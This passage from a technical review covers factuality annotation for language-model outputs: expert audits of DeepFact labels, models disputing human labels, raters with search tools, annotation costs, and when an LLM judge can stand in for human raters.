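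Ruling on a dispute took a little over half as long as judging a claim from scratch in the first audit and about 30% as long in the next two, based on dividing the time shares by the number of claims. Huang and colleagues also calculated that the labels would have reached 89.5% if the specialists had ruled on three quarters of the disputes, but only 76.2% if they had ruled on one quarter.

### Whether the model persuaded the experts

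An expert who reads a model's argument may accept it because it sounds convincing, as people often did in the experiments on explanations. Huang and colleagues tried to limit this by not telling the specialists how good each model was and by warning them that both the model and their own labels could be wrong. They also tracked what happened to each test item. The published percentages match the first audit and correspond to these counts:

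| Specialist's first verdict | Model's verdict | Items | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted 32 of the 40 good corrections but only 4 of the 23 bad ones. They scored 80%, while copying the model would have scored 73%, its own accuracy on these items. This is good evidence that they were weighing the arguments, at least those from the weakest of the three challengers, but a stronger model's wrong arguments may be harder to reject.

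Unlike most participants in the explanation experiments, the specialists knew the subject and had reached their own verdict before seeing the model's. The study can't separate the effects of these two advantages, so it doesn't show that crowd workers could do the same job.

The audit couldn't fix mistakes that the specialist and the model shared. These made up 16 of the 28 errors left after the first audit, and finding them took a challenger that didn't share them. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they used models as auditors. Labels were more accurate after one model audited another than when the audited model worked alone, and it made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker model did the auditing. The quality of the evidence the two models found seemed to matter more.

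Some of the improvement may also have come from letting people reconsider their verdicts. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), people who rechecked their own marks on machine translations without help marked more errors on average than they had the first time. *DeepFact* had no group that reconsidered its verdicts without a model's argument, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point rise came from the model.

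Scores need more caution when the system being scored helped revise the labels. DeepFact-Eval proposed many of the label changes, and Huang and colleagues then tested it against those labels. With GPT-4.1 it scored 83.4%, while the best of the other systems scored 69.1%. Part of this lead could come from labels that reflect DeepFact-Eval's own way of searching and reasoning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk for future versions, which they plan to update mainly with AI auditors. They will have experts recheck the labels once changes affect more than 5% of the verdicts.

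### When human labels lose to a second look

An automatic checker had also corrected human labels in a study before *DeepFact*. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks each claim against web search results, as VeriScore does. SAFE's labels differed from crowd workers' on some facts, and when the researchers examined a sample of these disagreements, they judged SAFE right in most of them.

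A result like this shows which of two raters is more accurate, but not how accurate either is. For yes/no labels, one side of every dispute must be right. If the two disagree on a share $D$ of items and the machine is right in a share $w$ of the disputes, then

$$\text{machine accuracy} - \text{human accuracy} = D(2w - 1)$$

A machine that disputes 20% of the raters' labels and is right about 70% of those is 8 percentage points more accurate than the raters. Both could still be wrong about many of the items they agree on.

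SAFE's advantage over crowd workers also didn't hold on harder material. On *DeepFact*'s claims, it scored 55.9% and accepted only 41% of the supported ones. It checks claims against short extracts from search results, but the support for a claim in a research report is often spread across a paper.

Later studies show that machines aren't always right in these disputes. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used four language models together to recheck 160 labels from each of four test sets. The labels recorded whether one text was consistent with another. Two of the researchers then judged every disputed item without seeing the original label or the models' answer, and discussed any disagreements. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates and assume that the undisputed labels were right.

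| Test set | Labels the models disputed | Labels found wrong | Accuracy of original labels | Accuracy of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (news summaries) | 39% | 17% | 83% | 78% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34% | 21% | 79% | 87% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 18% | 8% | 92% | 91% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 23% | 6% | 94% | 84% |

The models were right in slightly under half of the disputes and more accurate than the original labels only on dialogue. They were more reliable when they were confident, and more than two thirds of the labels they disputed with over 95% confidence were wrong. A second check overturned roughly one in six of the labels sampled from MNBM, a widely used collection from the 2020 summarisation study by Maynez and colleagues.

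The original labels did better still in an audit of cybersecurity tests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic checker with web search to examine 998 reference answers that most of the tested models had disputed. The checker found 23.8% of the answers wrong and 65.4% right, and couldn't settle the rest. Disagreement from most models is therefore useful for choosing which labels to review, but replacing every disputed label with the majority's answer would have introduced far more errors than it removed.

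Huang and colleagues also got mixed results when they checked older test sets. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 90 of 200 labels in ExpertQA, a set of expert-written questions with answers from language models. Experts reviewed 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the experts could settle 10 of the disputes they judged and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on only 4. In 12 other SciFact disputes, the evidence supplied with the label didn't support it. One claim labeled as supported was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The cited study had found no convincing link for common variants, but it had reported a possible higher risk from a rare mutation.

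Reviewing only the disagreements between people can miss errors they share, as auditing a model can. For *PEDANTS* (2024), a study of whether short answers match a reference, two crowd workers labelled each of 6,626 answers and disagreed on 801. The researchers settled those by hand but left the other 5,825 unexamined, including any on which both workers were wrong. Even a general quality check can leave many errors. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) examined 100 human labels that had passed such a check and found 26% of them wrong after comparing them with a model's output. The labels described how research papers had collected their data.

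### Annotators with search tools

A search tool might help raters avoid such errors. Findeis, Weers and colleagues tested this on AI raters in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (July 2025), comparing them with unaided language models and people. They had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 questions and planted one to three factual errors, such as a wrong name or date, in one answer of each pair. A good rater should prefer the other answer.

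Three people without special expertise chose the right answer 76.8% of the time when they had a preference, but they called 18% of the pairs ties. Their score falls to about 72% if a tie counts as half a right answer, and to 63% if it counts as wrong.

With a simple instruction to pick the better answer, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time. Adding a fact-checking tool based on SAFE raised this to 81%. But with a longer instruction that also asked GPT-4o to write its own answer first, accuracy was 78% without any search, and adding the tool raised it by only two points. Giving GPT-4o access to search without a fixed procedure for using it didn't noticeably improve accuracy.

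The best AI raters with tools were therefore more accurate than these people, but the study doesn't show how much the same tools would help people. Nahar and colleagues' experiment, in which people had to search for themselves, is better evidence of this.

### What expertise costs and what it buys

The studies with cost or time figures used such different tasks that their accuracy figures can't rank the raters.

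| Raters | Task | Accuracy | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (Jain and colleagues) | Sentences, with free web search | 75% alone, 81% combined | About 2.4 minutes per verdict |
| Professional raters (Niwa and colleagues) | Claims, with up to ten pages to read | Not measured with hidden items | $7.50 for three verdicts |
| Specialists (Huang and colleagues) | Claims in research reports from their own fields | 61% of test items alone, 91% after audits | About 25 minutes and $13 per claim, including audits |

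The specialists' costs are estimates based on 400 hours of work, 944 claims and average pay of $30 an hour. The specialists scored lower than the crowd workers because most of their test items were false and their material was harder. Crowd workers would probably have done worse on the same reports.

Comparing raters fairly requires giving them the same texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three PhD students, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models apply the same written rules to 100 texts for each of 14 political science classification tasks. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, while crowd workers agreed with the students much less. All three groups tended to disagree about the same texts, and clearer rules raised agreement among both people and models.

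The students probably did better than crowd workers because they were careful and trained in the subject. More senior raters aren't always better. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, professors often paid less attention to fine detail than PhD students who were following the latest papers, so the researchers recruited only current students. A few careful crowd workers, checked with hidden test items, may be enough for everyday facts that anyone can look up. Specialists are worth the extra money when a rater needs to know the field to notice that a sentence has swapped two authors or overstated a result.

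Models are far cheaper than any of these people. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut this to $0.21 but lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. Researchers used GPT models to label all of *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual dataset of claims from model answers, for about $50. They had two people label 511 of the claims for comparison.

### When an LLM judge can replace a person

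Because of the low price, researchers may want to replace human raters with a model once it agrees with people often enough. Nakamura and colleagues argue that in their tasks, annotation quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders. That argument is reasonable for deciding whether a speech is about security, where the text may have no single right label, but it is weaker for checking facts, because a model and a person can agree on a common misconception.

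High agreement can also hide large differences between judges. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, used three LLM judges to check whether YouTube videos supported 11,943 claims that Gemini had based on them. On a sample of 101 claims, each judge agreed with a human annotator at least 90% of the time. But across the full set, one judge found 3.7% of claims unsupported, while another found 18.7%.

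The sample contained about equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges, had accepted and flagged. This is an efficient way to check the judge's flags, and the annotator upheld 46 of the 51. It is a weaker check on the claims the judge accepted. The annotator found no errors among those 50 claims, but if 6% of all accepted claims were unsupported, a random sample of 50 would still contain none about 5% of the time. When a judge accepts nearly every claim, 6% of the accepted claims could be more than the total it flagged. Researchers who want to estimate how much false content a model produces therefore need to check many accepted claims as well as the flagged ones.

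An LLM judge can reasonably replace a person when it does at least as well as the person on both rates, on the same hidden test items and on the kind of text it will judge. The items should include natural errors as well as planted ones, and their answers should not come from the judge or a closely related model. People should still check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, since a judge that works well on one model's answers may miss errors in the next model's.

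People can also check only the doubtful items, as in Jain and colleagues' study. Nakamura and colleagues suggest choosing the texts on which several models disagree. Either way, people never see the claims that every model confidently gets wrong, so they also have to check some items at random.
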